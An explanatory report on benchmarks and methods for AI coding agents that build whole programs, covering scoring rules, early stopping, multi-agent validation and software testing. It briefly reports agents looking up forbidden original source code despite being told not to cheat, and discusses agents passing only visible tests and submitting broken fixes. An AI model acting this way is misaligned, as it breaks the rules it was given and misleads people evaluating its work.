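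Yang and colleagues also tried requiring agents to use a different programming language from the original program's. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but the three GPT models each did 4.2 percent better, which would be unexpected if they had been reciting code from memory. The researchers suspect that the models are poor at choosing a language, and that the rule pushed some of them toward one that suited them better.

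Agents can also copy existing code deliberately. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of language models flagged 36 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, mostly for looking up the original source code. The panel's verdicts were split on about half the tasks, so the true rate is uncertain. The agents in these experiments work offline to prevent such copying.

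### Making an application that someone can use

A command-line program takes text and returns text, so a test can compare the output with the right answer. A web application has pages, buttons, accounts and saved data, and different developers would lay it out differently, so benchmarks have to test it roughly as a person would use it.

*Vibe Code Bench* (2026), also run by Vals AI, has 100 specifications for web applications. Another agent grades the finished applications by trying to complete 964 workflows in a browser, such as signing up or placing an order. Fable 5.2 has the best score, 83.52 percent, and no model passes every test consistently.

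In *ViBench*, researchers from the investment firm Georgian and the app-building company Replit started from 15 applications that Replit's customers had made. Georgian's *Vibe Check* explains that the team wrote plain-English descriptions of what each application should do, with no instructions on how to build it. They then wrote test plans that follow a user's actions, such as clicking through a booking. Replit uses ViBench together with experiments on live users to decide whether to change its product, according to *Partial Routing* (2026). The same paper reports a score of 74.3 for a single agent and up to 88.1 when that agent delegated parts of the work. Some of that gain could be luck, since it comes from one run over 15 applications.

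These scores are much higher than 19 percent, but they give credit for parts of an application. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) is stricter. It identifies the core tasks that each application exists to support, sets mandatory conditions for each task, and accepts the application only if a single build passes all of them. Agents scored high on individual tasks, but the share of whole applications that passed was substantially lower. The rejected applications broke mandatory rules, saved inconsistent data, or left a core function incomplete.

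*RepoGenesis* (2026) found a similar gap in microservices, small server programs that other programs call over a network. Some systems produced services that all started, and the services offered up to 73.91 percent of the functions in their descriptions. But the best system's success rate on the tests was only 23.67 percent in Python and 21.45 percent in Java. Starting up and showing the right buttons is therefore weak evidence that an application works.

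### Why high scores leave so few finished programs

The table gives the share of tasks on which each model passed every hidden test. The ProgramBench figures are from Vals AI, and the other two columns are from Ding and colleagues.

| Model | E2E-SWE | NL2Repo-Bench | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 22.1% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 19.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
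| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 13.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 14.4% | 2.0% |

The typical program in ProgramBench is only slightly longer than the typical one in E2E-SWE, yet the same models almost never finish it. Besides having to discover the required behaviour, they face far more tests. If a program has a chance $q$ of passing each test, and the tests are independent of one another, its chance of passing all $n$ of them is

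$$P(\text{all pass}) = q^n$$

A program that is 99 percent likely to pass any one test will pass all of 38 tests, the median in E2E-SWE, 68 percent of the time. It will pass all of 770 tests, the median in ProgramBench, only 0.04 percent of the time. Strict scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable unless their tests are similar in number and thoroughness.

Real failures cluster together. Fable 5.2 passes 87.8 percent of the tests in ProgramBench on average. If its failures were independent, it would have almost no chance of passing 770 tests without a failure, but it finished 38 programs.

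Failed tests cluster in two ways. First, some programs are harder than others. Fable 5.2 passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 127 of the 200 programs, which implies that it averaged between 67 and 73 percent on the other 73. Second, one mistake can cause many failures within a single program. If a copy prints dates in the wrong format, it fails every test whose expected output contains a date.

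Models with similar partial scores can have very different strict scores. GPT-6 Astra passes 85.4 percent of the tests on average, only 2.4 points less than Fable 5.2, but it finished 11 programs while Fable finished 38. Much of the difference comes from the last few percent of tests. Fable 5.2 had 89 programs that passed at least 95 percent of their tests but not all of them. A program with 770 tests could fail as many as 38 and still be in this group.

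Which of two models does better can depend on the measure. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports NL2Repo-Bench scores of 75.3 for Opus 5, 56.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 45.1 for GPT-5.5. But when Ding and colleagues counted only complete successes, GPT-5.5 finished 13 of the 104 libraries and GPT-5.6 Sol finished 8. The two sets of experiments may have used different settings, and a gap of five libraries in a single run is weak evidence of a real difference.

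### Should nearly finished count?

Ding and colleagues give two reasons for the all-or-nothing rule. First, a program is an integrated whole, so one missing function can make it useless however well the rest works. The clinic's booking program might pass 39 of 40 tests but fail the one on overlapping appointments, the problem the clinic wanted it to solve. Second, partial scores depend on how finely the tests are divided. If an engineer writes fifty tests for logging in and one for payments, logging in counts fifty times as much toward the score. Yang and colleagues agree that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably track how much of a program works, and recommend using it only to compare models.

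But the strict rule counts Opus 4.7's copy of gotree as a failure, the same as an empty folder. Epoch AI calls the copy near-perfect, and most biologists who use the toolkit would surely agree. Like partial scores, the strict rule ignores how serious a fault is. It can also hide progress. In May, nine models tied at zero on ProgramBench, although Opus 4.7 had nearly finished some programs and other models were nowhere close.

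The strict rule also magnifies test writers' mistakes. If one test in a thousand is unfair, a program with 38 tests has about a 4 percent chance of facing at least one, and a program with 770 tests has a 54 percent chance. Yang and colleagues partly address this problem. They found no tests that rely on undocumented options, and an agent can in principle discover any expected output by running the original program, if there is one.

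JoyFrontBench's rule is a sensible compromise, because it requires the core tasks to work and tolerates faults elsewhere. But somebody has to decide which tasks are core and how much completion is enough, and the application's users may disagree with those decisions.

The strict score is the better guide for someone who intends to leave an agent alone and use whatever it delivers. A benchmark's tests exist before the agent starts, and the graders can see which ones failed. A clinic manager has no such tests, so a program that would pass 99 percent of a thorough set looks the same to the manager as one that would pass all of them, until somebody runs into the fault. The gotree result is excellent news for a company with developers who can finish the job, but neither kind of score measures how much work remains, which is what the company would most like to know.

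### What the tasks supply

Almost all of these benchmarks begin after somebody has decided what the program should do. Ding and colleagues describe a process in which a person and a language model first turn a project's goals into a specification and an agent then implements it, but they test only the implementation. The specification gives the agent nearly everything it needs to pass. In ProgramBench and MirrorCode, the agent can settle any question about what the copy should do by checking the original program. The freelance tasks from Upwork showed that agents do far worse when they have only a client's first request.

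The web benchmarks come closer to an ordinary request, but they still score only behaviours specified in advance. JoyFrontBench also includes only applications that don't depend on outside services. A clinic's program might have to send text messages, take payments and import ten years of patient records from an older system, and few of the tasks in these benchmarks involve that kind of work. The copying benchmarks also don't measure speed. Yang and colleagues note that a copy could be orders of magnitude slower than the original and still pass every test.

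The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real, paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

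Opus 5.5 copied 37 of 200 programs and Fable 5.2 copied 38, but Fable succeeds about twice as often on the index of freelance work, where results are held to a client's standard. Satisfying a client may require abilities that copying doesn't, such as working out what a brief leaves unstated. The index also covers freelance work other than software, though, and Fable's advantage may come mostly from that work.

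## How an agent decides that the work is finished

A program is complete when it does everything its specification calls for. Strictly, a program that lacks a required feature is also incorrect, but developers and agents check programs part by part, and every part they built can work while much of the program is missing. For example, a clinic's booking program might reject every overlapping appointment but have no way to cancel one.

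Missing features are a common reason for failure. Vals AI first ran *Vibe Code Bench*, its web application benchmark, on 16 models. When an application started but then failed tests, the agent had left out a feature that the specification required in 46.7 percent of cases. Wrong data and faulty server logic accounted for 1.9 percent.

### Why agents stop early

In the first ProgramBench experiment, agents usually handed in unfinished programs well before the 1,000-step limit. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls to the model and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 93.

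*What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) gives a plausible explanation of why an agent may stop before the work is finished. The report comes from Factory, the company that makes a coding agent called Droid. An agent divides a large task into pieces, builds one, devises a check for it, and moves on when the check passes. It bases the code and the checks on the same understanding of the task, so if it never thought of a feature, it neither builds the feature nor tests for it, and all its checks pass. Each decision may be reasonable, but the agent ends up with no failing test to give it a reason to continue.

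An agent can also notice a feature and then leave it out of the program. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running GPT-5.5 that had to copy gomplate, a program for filling in text templates. On its fourth turn, the agent retrieved a full index of gomplate's function groups, but it never mentioned six of them again in the remaining 25 turns. The finished copy contained 17 groups, and the missing six caused 126 test failures.

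Chen, Chang and colleagues had one agent explore the original program and write a specification before another agent wrote any code. Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, this raised the share of passed tests by 6.9 to 21.3 percent, depending on which of four models was used. It also moves the decision about when to stop to an earlier stage, because the first agent has to decide for itself when the specification is complete.

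Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working too early as it approached the limit of its context window. Engineers called this "context anxiety" and worked around it by starting a fresh agent with a written handover. The next model, Opus 4.5, mostly didn't have the problem.

On small jobs, agents tend to stop late. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved every version of the code that agents produced while fixing single faults, and afterwards ran the benchmark's tests on each version. In their main experiments, with two open models, a median of 35 to 60 percent of the steps in successful runs came after the code was correct. The agents spent most of those steps rerunning tests and rereading files. In 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version.

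Agents can also keep going when they cannot succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable repair tasks and added obstacles that only outside help could remove. Nearly every agent that needed help gathered enough evidence to know it, yet a third continued until their budget ran out.

An agent may stop before the work is finished or continue after it is done, so its decision to stop is a poor guide to the state of the work. Which error it makes probably depends on the task. A single fault has a short description, so an agent that is unsure whether it has fixed the fault can do little except check again. A whole program has hundreds of behaviours, and the agent has to list them before it can notice that one is missing.

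### Factory's experiment

In August 2026 Factory tested whether agents would build more of a program if they first had to write down what would count as finished. It chose 24 of the hardest ProgramBench tasks, in which an agent copies a program that it can run but not read. Three models, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted each task in two ways. In one, a single agent built the program, checked its own work and decided when to stop. In the other, three agents running the same model shared the job:

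- The validator measures how closely the new program matches the original.
- The implementer writes the code.
- The orchestrator decides what to do next and when to deliver.

Before the implementer writes any code, the validator explores the original program and writes a large set of test cases, giving some behaviours more weight than others. For a task to copy GDAL, a toolkit for maps and satellite images, it wrote hundreds of cases. Each case runs the same command on the original and the copy in identical folders. It then compares, byte by byte, the exit code, the normal output, the error messages and every file the command created, changed or deleted. The validator allowed only two exceptions, a memory address and a date, because the original program didn't produce the same bytes for them every time.

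After that, the agents work in a loop. The validator runs its cases on the latest version and groups the failures by cause. The orchestrator throws out findings that look invalid and turns the rest into instructions. One set of instructions for GDAL began with about 60 commands that existed only as placeholders, sorted by how much of the test set depended on them. The implementer then runs the original program to see how those commands behave, and writes the code.

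The implementer never sees the cases themselves. A few hundred cases are a small sample of what GDAL can do, and an implementer that could read them might make exactly those cases pass and neglect everything else. A high score would then be weak evidence that the rest of the program works. Hiding the cases hinders the implementer little, because it can still run the original program as often as it likes. The validator may add cases as it learns more, but it may not relax them to suit what the implementer has built.

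With Fable 5, the single agent wrote 17,000 lines of code for GDAL and judged the work finished after 15 hours, but its code passed only 36 percent of the benchmark's hidden tests. The three-agent system wrote 115,000 lines in 197 hours, and its code passed 90 percent. None of the agents saw the hidden tests, so the three-agent system hadn't only learned to satisfy its own validator.

The table gives the median result for each model over the tasks that Factory could score.

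| Model | Tests passed, single agent | Tests passed, system | Hours, single agent | Hours, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.7% | 89.3% | 8.5 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.1% | 75.4% | 9 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | 66.2% | 1.5 | 24 |

The system sometimes lowered scores. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on lnav, a program for reading log files, fell from 43.5 to 20.6 percent, and two other scores fell by smaller amounts. No graded run with any model passed every hidden test, so all of these programs would count as failures under ProgramBench's strict rule.

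There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. Factory is building this structure into a product, and it picked the tasks by hand. It dropped some candidates because the single agent already did about as well as anyone could, leaving the system little to add. In six of the 24 comparisons for Fable 5, Claude Opus did the work because safety blocks had stopped Fable.

Each condition also had only one run per task, which matters most for the GDAL example. The best single agent on GDAL scored 58.5 percent, so Fable's 36 percent was a low starting point, and how much it would vary between runs is unknown. Still, a 30-point improvement in the median of two different models is hard to attribute to luck.

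### Structure or computation?

The system also used far more computation than the single agent, 14 times as much on GDAL. Luan argues that the budget doesn't explain the difference between the two, because every single-agent run stopped on its own and would not have used a larger budget.

That is true of an agent left to itself, but a developer doesn't have to accept its decision. A short script can restart the agent every time it stops and tell it to look for what is missing. Factory didn't try this, so its experiment doesn't separate the effect of the validator from the effect of simply making the agent continue.

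On GDAL, the implementer used 97 percent of the system's budget and the validator only 2 percent, so nearly all the extra spending went to writing the program. The most likely explanation is that the validator's findings gave the implementer a reason to continue, and the additional work produced the additional features. It is not known whether a reason to continue that used even less of the budget would have worked as well.

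A better experiment would restart a single agent until it had spent as much as the system. If the agent scored about the same, persistence would explain the gain. If its score stalled at 50 or 60 percent while it kept spending, the system's structure would explain it. Another group of single agents could write a full set of test cases before coding, which would separate the benefit of setting a standard early from the benefit of having a different agent apply it. Another group could use the three roles but let the implementer read the test cases. The experiment would need several runs per task, on randomly chosen tasks, and would be expensive.

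Ding and colleagues found that the highest effort setting didn't help Opus 4.8 finish more programs, which gives some reason to doubt that computation alone is enough. This evidence is weak, though, because reasoning longer before each action is different from being sent back to look for missing features.

### Keeping a list outside the model

Because compaction can drop parts of a plan, developers often have agents keep the plan in files. In a pattern presented at the developer conference AI Engineer (2026), one agent turns a request, such as building a copy of the messaging service Slack, into a list of features, each with a flag recording whether it passes its tests. The agent also creates a progress file and a repository. A later session can read these files and continue where the last one stopped.

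Anthropic has described a more elaborate version with a planner, a builder and an evaluator. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agree in writing what "done" will mean. For one stage of a program for making video games, the agreement had 27 criteria. A single agent given the same request built a game maker in which the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost.

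When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed parts of this arrangement one at a time to find out which still mattered. The builder could now work for over two hours without dividing the job into stages, but without the planner it started coding immediately and built fewer features. The evaluator remained useful on harder projects. In a music-production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found a record button that switched on and off but recorded nothing. These are one engineer's impressions of a few runs, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how large the effects are.

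A written list helps an agent remember its plan, but the plan may still be wrong. The planner turned one sentence about a game maker into 16 features, some of which the engineer's standing instructions had encouraged. An agent that finishes all 16 has completed the planner's specification, which may include features the user never wanted and omit some they did want.

### Dividing the work among sub-agents

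Several coding tools let an agent create sub-agents that work at the same time, each with its own context window. In principle this suits large programs, since no single agent has to keep everything in its context. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 354 tasks with Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, running every task once with sub-agents and once without.

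Whether sub-agents helped depended on the size of the task. On LoopsBench, which has the largest tasks in the study, Claude Code fully solved 21.4 percent with sub-agents and 7.1 percent without. On single faults from SWE-bench, it scored 59 percent with sub-agents and 83 percent without. Sub-agents multiplied the number of tokens by between 1.41 and 3.31, depending on the tool. The average run also took longer with them in 14 of the 15 combinations of tool and benchmark.

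Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents enabled and found coordination failures in 650. Most often, agents wrote to the same files at the same time and overwrote one another's work. Less often, they left part of the work undone, which could ruin the result. In one case, the main agent assigned the parsers, documentation, examples and other parts of a Python library to five sub-agents, but assigned the core module to no one. The resulting library passed none of its tests.

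Another run shows how a reasonable division of labour can fail. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to copy seqtk, a tool for processing DNA sequences. After 17.5 minutes it divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents, then waited for all of them to report, assuming they had two hours. When time ran out, 18 sub-agents were still working. The program compiled, but some commands were missing, and it passed 92 of 440 tests.

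Such short deadlines make the study a harsh test of parallel work. On ProgramBench, runs with Claude Code and Kimi Code averaged about 40 minutes, whereas the benchmark normally allows six hours. No agent finished a program, with or without sub-agents, and more time might have favoured either arrangement.

Sub-agents helped when the main agent gave them separate pieces and combined the results itself. In one rebuild of a library that extracts text from web pages, the main agent wrote the central algorithm while eight sub-agents handled supporting files and checks. This parallel run took under 8 minutes, compared with just over 12 for the non-parallel run, and both versions passed every test. In other cases, a sub-agent working independently found a mistake the main agent had missed.

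### Testing during the build

Agents can find some gaps by using the program while they build it. Among the 16 models in the first *Vibe Code Bench* results, those that more often opened their applications in a browser tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.72, and it stayed the same after controlling for how long each model worked. The number of edits a model made barely correlated with its score (0.09).

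This doesn't prove that testing caused the better scores. Stronger models may both test more and write better code, and 16 models is a small sample. Running the same model with and without a browser would show whether testing made the difference. Testing also has the limitation Luan identified. An agent that clicks through the pages it built will find a broken button, but will notice a missing page only if it compares the application with the specification.

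### A C compiler from an endless loop

Another way to deal with early stopping is to keep the agent working indefinitely. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. His article, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes the whole arrangement as a short script that starts a new session whenever the last one ends, forever. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress and failed approaches. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file in a shared folder, so that no other agent would take it.

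This worked well while there were many separate failing tests, since each agent could choose a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one enormous task. All 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault wasn't in that selection, and if it failed, the agents could narrow the search. Each agent could then look for a different fault in different files.

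After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a compiler of 100,000 lines. It could build a working Linux for three families of processor and passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites. But it was incomplete. It relied on GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slowly. Its own assembler and linker (the tools that turn its output into a runnable file) were unreliable. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but couldn't, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

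The agents wrote the compiler without a person steering the code, while Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests, watching for mistakes and adding tests to catch each new kind. With an endless loop, therefore, whoever writes the tests and pays the bill has to decide when the program is finished. Carlini warns that people who see passing tests will easily assume that the job is done, and that it rarely is.

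### Fermat's Last Theorem

In mathematics, an agent can have an exact list of what remains. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and Anthropic later used Claude to rewrite a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Dozens of agents proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines, finishing in 11 days.

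The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform for shared proofs, which *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

On this platform, an agent may prove a theorem by relying on other statements that nobody has proved yet. Suppose it relies on $L_1$ to $L_k$ to prove the theorem $T$. Lean checks that

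$$L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_k \vdash T$$

where the symbol again means "follows from". Once Lean accepts this step, the unproved statements among $L_1$ to $L_k$ are all that stands between the agents and $T$. Each becomes a task that another agent can take on separately, perhaps by breaking it down further. When agents have proved the last open statement, the platform marks $T$ as proved. No agent has to judge whether the work is finished, and none can overlook a necessary step, because Lean would reject the argument that left it out.

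The list doesn't show how much work is left, since one open statement might take an hour and another a week. A statement may also turn out to be false. In a different project on the platform, one agent built on a statement that another agent then disproved, and they had to restate it, adding a condition that had been missing. People also have to make sure that $T$ means what they intend. For Fermat's theorem this was easy, because the main public library of Lean mathematics already contained the statement, and a program confirmed that $T$ matched it.

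The success also doesn't show how much the platform contributed. Chen, Lu and colleagues note that their own projects combined newer models with a better way of organising the work, and that they can't separate the effects of the two. Anthropic's failed attempts suggest that the way the work was organised mattered, but Anthropic didn't report a controlled comparison.

Most software has no written equivalent of $T$. Factory's validator had to sample GDAL's behaviour and infer from the failures what the implementer still had to build. The copy still failed 64 of the 657 hidden tests when the orchestrator decided it was ready to deliver.

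## What tests can and cannot show

Factory's validator could find the right answer for any GDAL command by running the original program. Most people who commission a program have no original to compare it with. When the clinic's new program refuses a booking, for example, somebody has to know independently whether the refusal was correct.

A test consists of an input and an oracle, the means of judging whether the program's output for that input is right. In one test for the clinic, the input is a schedule in which Room 3 is booked from 10:00 to 11:00, plus a request for Room 3 from 10:30 to 11:30. The oracle is the expected answer, "refuse", which a developer wrote into the test.

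A computer can generate millions of test inputs, but for most of them nobody has written down the right answer. This is the oracle problem. Sometimes nobody knows the answer. *Testing code when you don't know the right answer* (Leth, 2026) describes an engine that reads a food journal and lists the foods that might be causing a person's symptoms. Neither the user nor the developer knows which foods belong on the list. The clinic would have the same difficulty if its program reported that no timetable could fit 200 appointments into six rooms.

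Developers often approve whatever the program produces and write a test that fails if a later version produces anything different. Leth considers this a good way to protect old code that someone is about to reorganise, but says that with a new program of this kind, "it just takes today's guess and protects it". Leth instead chose a food as the cause, invented journals around it, and checked whether the engine found it. Similarly, the clinic could draw up a full timetable, delete the times and rooms, and give the program only the appointments and their conditions. If the program then reported that no timetable was possible, it would be wrong, because the clinic had already made one.

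### Where the right answer can come from

Most tests are hand-written examples. A developer works out that 10:30 to 11:30 clashes with 10:00 to 11:00 and that 11:00 to 12:00 doesn't, and writes both answers down. Each answer takes some effort, and the tests cover only the cases the developer thought of.

In property-based testing, the developer writes a rule, called a property, and the computer checks it on randomly generated inputs. *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) defines a property as "a general fact about the system under test", such as that a physics simulation always conserves momentum. For the clinic, one property is that after any series of requests, no room has two patients booked in the same minute. A program that refuses every request has this property, so the developer also needs the property that every refused request clashes with a booking the program has already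 accepted. Together, these two properties determine the right answer for every series of new bookings.

If the random inputs spread bookings evenly over six rooms and 250 working days, any two bookings have only a 1 in 1,500 chance of being in the same room on the same day, so the test will rarely include a clash. A better generator puts the bookings in one or two rooms within a few hours.

Agents can also look for properties in existing code. Anthropic had an agent write property-based tests for popular Python libraries, including NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. The agent found hundreds of possible bugs, and the researchers reviewed each one to avoid sending false reports to the libraries' developers.

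Metamorphic testing checks how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way, so testers don't need the right answer for any single input. If the clinic's program finds a timetable for 200 appointments in six rooms, it must also find one for seven rooms, since it could leave the new room empty. Renumbering the rooms or cancelling an appointment shouldn't make the timetable impossible either. A program that breaks any of these rules has a fault. But a program can pass all three checks and still be wrong, for example by always reporting that no timetable exists.

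Differential testing gives the same input to two programs and compares their outputs. In *Differential Testing*, nchika (2026) traces the name's spread to a 1998 paper by McKeeman and tries the method on two implementations of the basic Unix commands. If the clinic already has a booking system, it could run last year's requests through both it and the new program. A difference in output wouldn't show which program was wrong, though, and if the old system allowed double bookings, the new program's output should differ.

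A developer can also write the second program just for testing. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) recommends writing a fast version of an algorithm and a slow, simple one, then comparing their answers. The clinic's slow version might list every minute in every room and mark the ones that are taken, which would be clumsy but hard to get wrong.

Matklad used random tests to look for a fault in a library that searches text for patterns. Given a pattern that matches either the letter "b" or any character followed by "abb", an older version of the library searched "zabb" and returned "b", although the whole word matches. Another developer's random tests had missed the fault because they had no oracle. Matklad's tests found it and another that matklad wasn't looking for. As matklad admits, this is weak evidence for the method, because matklad knew about the first fault in advance.

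Matklad also argues that anyone designing a reliable system should make sure it has an oracle. The developers of TigerBeetle, a database, exposed its internal timestamps so outside testers could find faults more easily. If the clinic's program reported which accepted booking caused each refusal, a wrong refusal would be easy to spot.

Anyone comparing two programs has to decide which differences matter. In *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared agent-built command-line tools with the human-written originals. An agent's tool had to finish without an error and make the same changes to files as the original, which excluded tools that ran without an error but did nothing. If a tool passed this check, the researchers compared its printed output with the original's. They compared the text character by character, ignoring spacing, measured its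 overall similarity, and had a language model judge whether the two outputs contained the same information.

Fuzzing sends a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and usually counts only a crash as a failure. A fuzzer might send the clinic's program a booking for 30 February, or a patient's name that is 10,000 characters long. This oracle takes no work to write, because no program should crash, but it misses every error that doesn't cause a crash, such as booking two patients into Room 3 at the same time.

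*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from rules specific to one program, such as that each voter can vote only once. Ordinary fuzzing checks universal properties such as memory safety, which matter a great deal in some software. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared a fuzzer with a system based on a language model, both of which Google uses to look for security faults in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Over six months, the fuzzer found 37 faults and the language model system found 45, with an overlap of 25 percent. Further experiments put the overlap at about 60 percent, but by either estimate each method found many faults that the other missed.

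### Judging the tests

When an agent delivers a program that passes its tests, the usual way to judge those tests is by line coverage, the share of the program's lines that they run. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test can't detect a fault in a line that never runs. Ding and colleagues measured coverage on the original programs to find functions that their tests had missed.

High coverage means much less. Here is the rule for new bookings, written in Python:

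```python
def can_book(new, accepted):
    for old in accepted:
        if (old.room == new.room
                and new.start < old.end
                and old.start < new.end):
            return False
    return True
```

The function uses the overlap rule to check the new request against each accepted booking in turn. If it finds a clash, it returns False, which means the program refuses the request. Otherwise it returns True.

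Suppose Room 3 is booked from 10:00 to 11:00, and the agent has written two tests. One requests Room 3 from 10:30 to 11:30 and checks that the program refuses. The other requests Room 3 from 14:00 to 15:00 and checks that the program accepts. Both tests pass, and together they run every line, so coverage is 100 percent.

Mutation testing measures something more useful, which is whether the tests detect faults. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as removing a condition, and runs the tests again. If a test now fails, the suite has detected the planted fault, and if every test still passes, the suite has missed it. The table shows five faults planted in the booking function.

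| Planted fault | What goes wrong | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Return True when there is a clash | The program accepts every request | Yes |
| Remove `new.start < old.end` | A booking that ended earlier blocks later ones | Yes |
| Remove `old.start < new.end` | A 10:00 booking blocks a request for 8:00 to 9:00 | No |
| Remove the comparison of rooms | A booking in Room 3 blocks Room 4 | No |
| Change `new.start < old.end` to `<=` | A request can't start at 11:00, when the earlier booking ends | No |

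The tests catch two of the five mistakes, so an agent that made any of the other three would have delivered a faulty program with full coverage and no failing tests. Each missed mistake also shows which test is missing. Requests for Room 3 from 8:00 to 9:00, Room 4 from 10:30 to 11:30, and Room 3 from 11:00 to 12:00 should all succeed, and testing them catches all three mistakes.

Mutation testing also has limits. Some changes don't alter what the program does, so no test can catch them, and someone has to recognise those cases. Large programs need thousands of planted faults, each with its own run of the tests. More seriously, a tool can plant faults only in code that exists, and coverage likewise measures only existing code. If the agent left out the check for clashes when a receptionist moves an appointment, there is no line to change, and the suite could catch every planted fault while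 the program still double-booked rooms.

Agents often write tests that look more thorough than they are. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for Zstd, a file compression format, under 26 sets of instructions. Most named a technique, such as fuzzing, property-based testing or mutation testing. One set was just "Make no mistakes", and another added nothing to the task. Luu ran each set 80 times at each of two effort settings and counted how often the program passed every hidden test. No technique did far better than the rest, and the runs with no added instructions did well above average.

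Luu found that the agents used the techniques superficially. In property-based tests they often generated completely random data, most of which the program rejected as invalid, or they checked something trivial. One part of the Zstd format uses four streams of data. Agents tested it with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up their order would still pass. (A planted fault that swapped two of the streams would have exposed this test as useless.)

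This shows only that mentioning a technique in a prompt doesn't make this model use it well. Luu saw much the same when the task was an email protocol. The techniques themselves may still be effective, but someone who wants good property-based tests from an agent probably has to supply the properties, or at least check that the tests would catch a bug added on purpose.

### From passing tests to a correct program

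Suppose the specification gives a right output $f(x)$ for every input $x$, and the tests use a finite set of inputs $T$. A program $P$ passes if

$$P(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in T$$

and it is correct if the same holds for every possible input. As long as some possible inputs lie outside $T$, passing doesn't entail correctness. A program could store the right answers for the inputs in $T$ and return nonsense for everything else.

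In small cases, tests can cover every combination of bookings. If the clinic opens for ten hours and bookings start and end on the quarter hour, there are 820 possible bookings for one room in a day. One accepted booking and one new request for that room make 672,400 combinations, which a computer can easily check. But ten bookings across six rooms make about $8 \times 10^{36}$ combinations. At a million tests per second, checking them all would take more than $10^{23}$ years.

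A developer who has read the code doesn't need to test every possible list of bookings. The function above compares the new request with each accepted booking separately, so if it handles every pair correctly, it will handle a list of any length correctly too. The tests establish that it handles the pairs, but no number of passing tests would show that it makes each comparison separately.

Most confidence in tests depends on premises that people rarely state. One is that the program treats similar inputs alike. If nothing in the code depends on the day of the week, a test that passes on Tuesday is good evidence that the program will work on Wednesday, but poor evidence that it will work on the day the clocks change. Most of the agent-built copies of Calendly got that day wrong.

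Tests also show less if the program can give different results for the same input. If two receptionists save clashing bookings, the result may depend on which request reaches the program first and by how many milliseconds. The program could pass a test of this a thousand times and still fail in the clinic. Tests are better evidence if the builder didn't write the code merely to pass them, which depends on how independent the tests are from the builder.

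If these premises hold, passing a test suite is good evidence that a program is correct to the extent that a faulty program would probably have failed. The share of planted faults that the suite catches gives only a rough estimate of that probability, because real faults may be harder to catch than planted ones, which are small edits to existing lines.

### When the tests are wrong

A test can fail a correct program because its expected result is wrong, or pass a faulty one because its checks are too lenient. Audits of two well-known benchmarks found many errors of both kinds, even in tests that experts had reviewed.

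SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which an agent must repair or extend an existing Python project. OpenAI assembled it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, each examined by at least six engineers. The audit found that 59.4 percent of the 138 had material problems in the tests or the task description. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't specify, and in another 18.8 percent, they checked for functions that it didn't mention.

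In one task, the agent had to improve a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the task description, so a correct solution failed if it used any other name. Another task came from a change that had fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one of the faults, but the tests checked all three.

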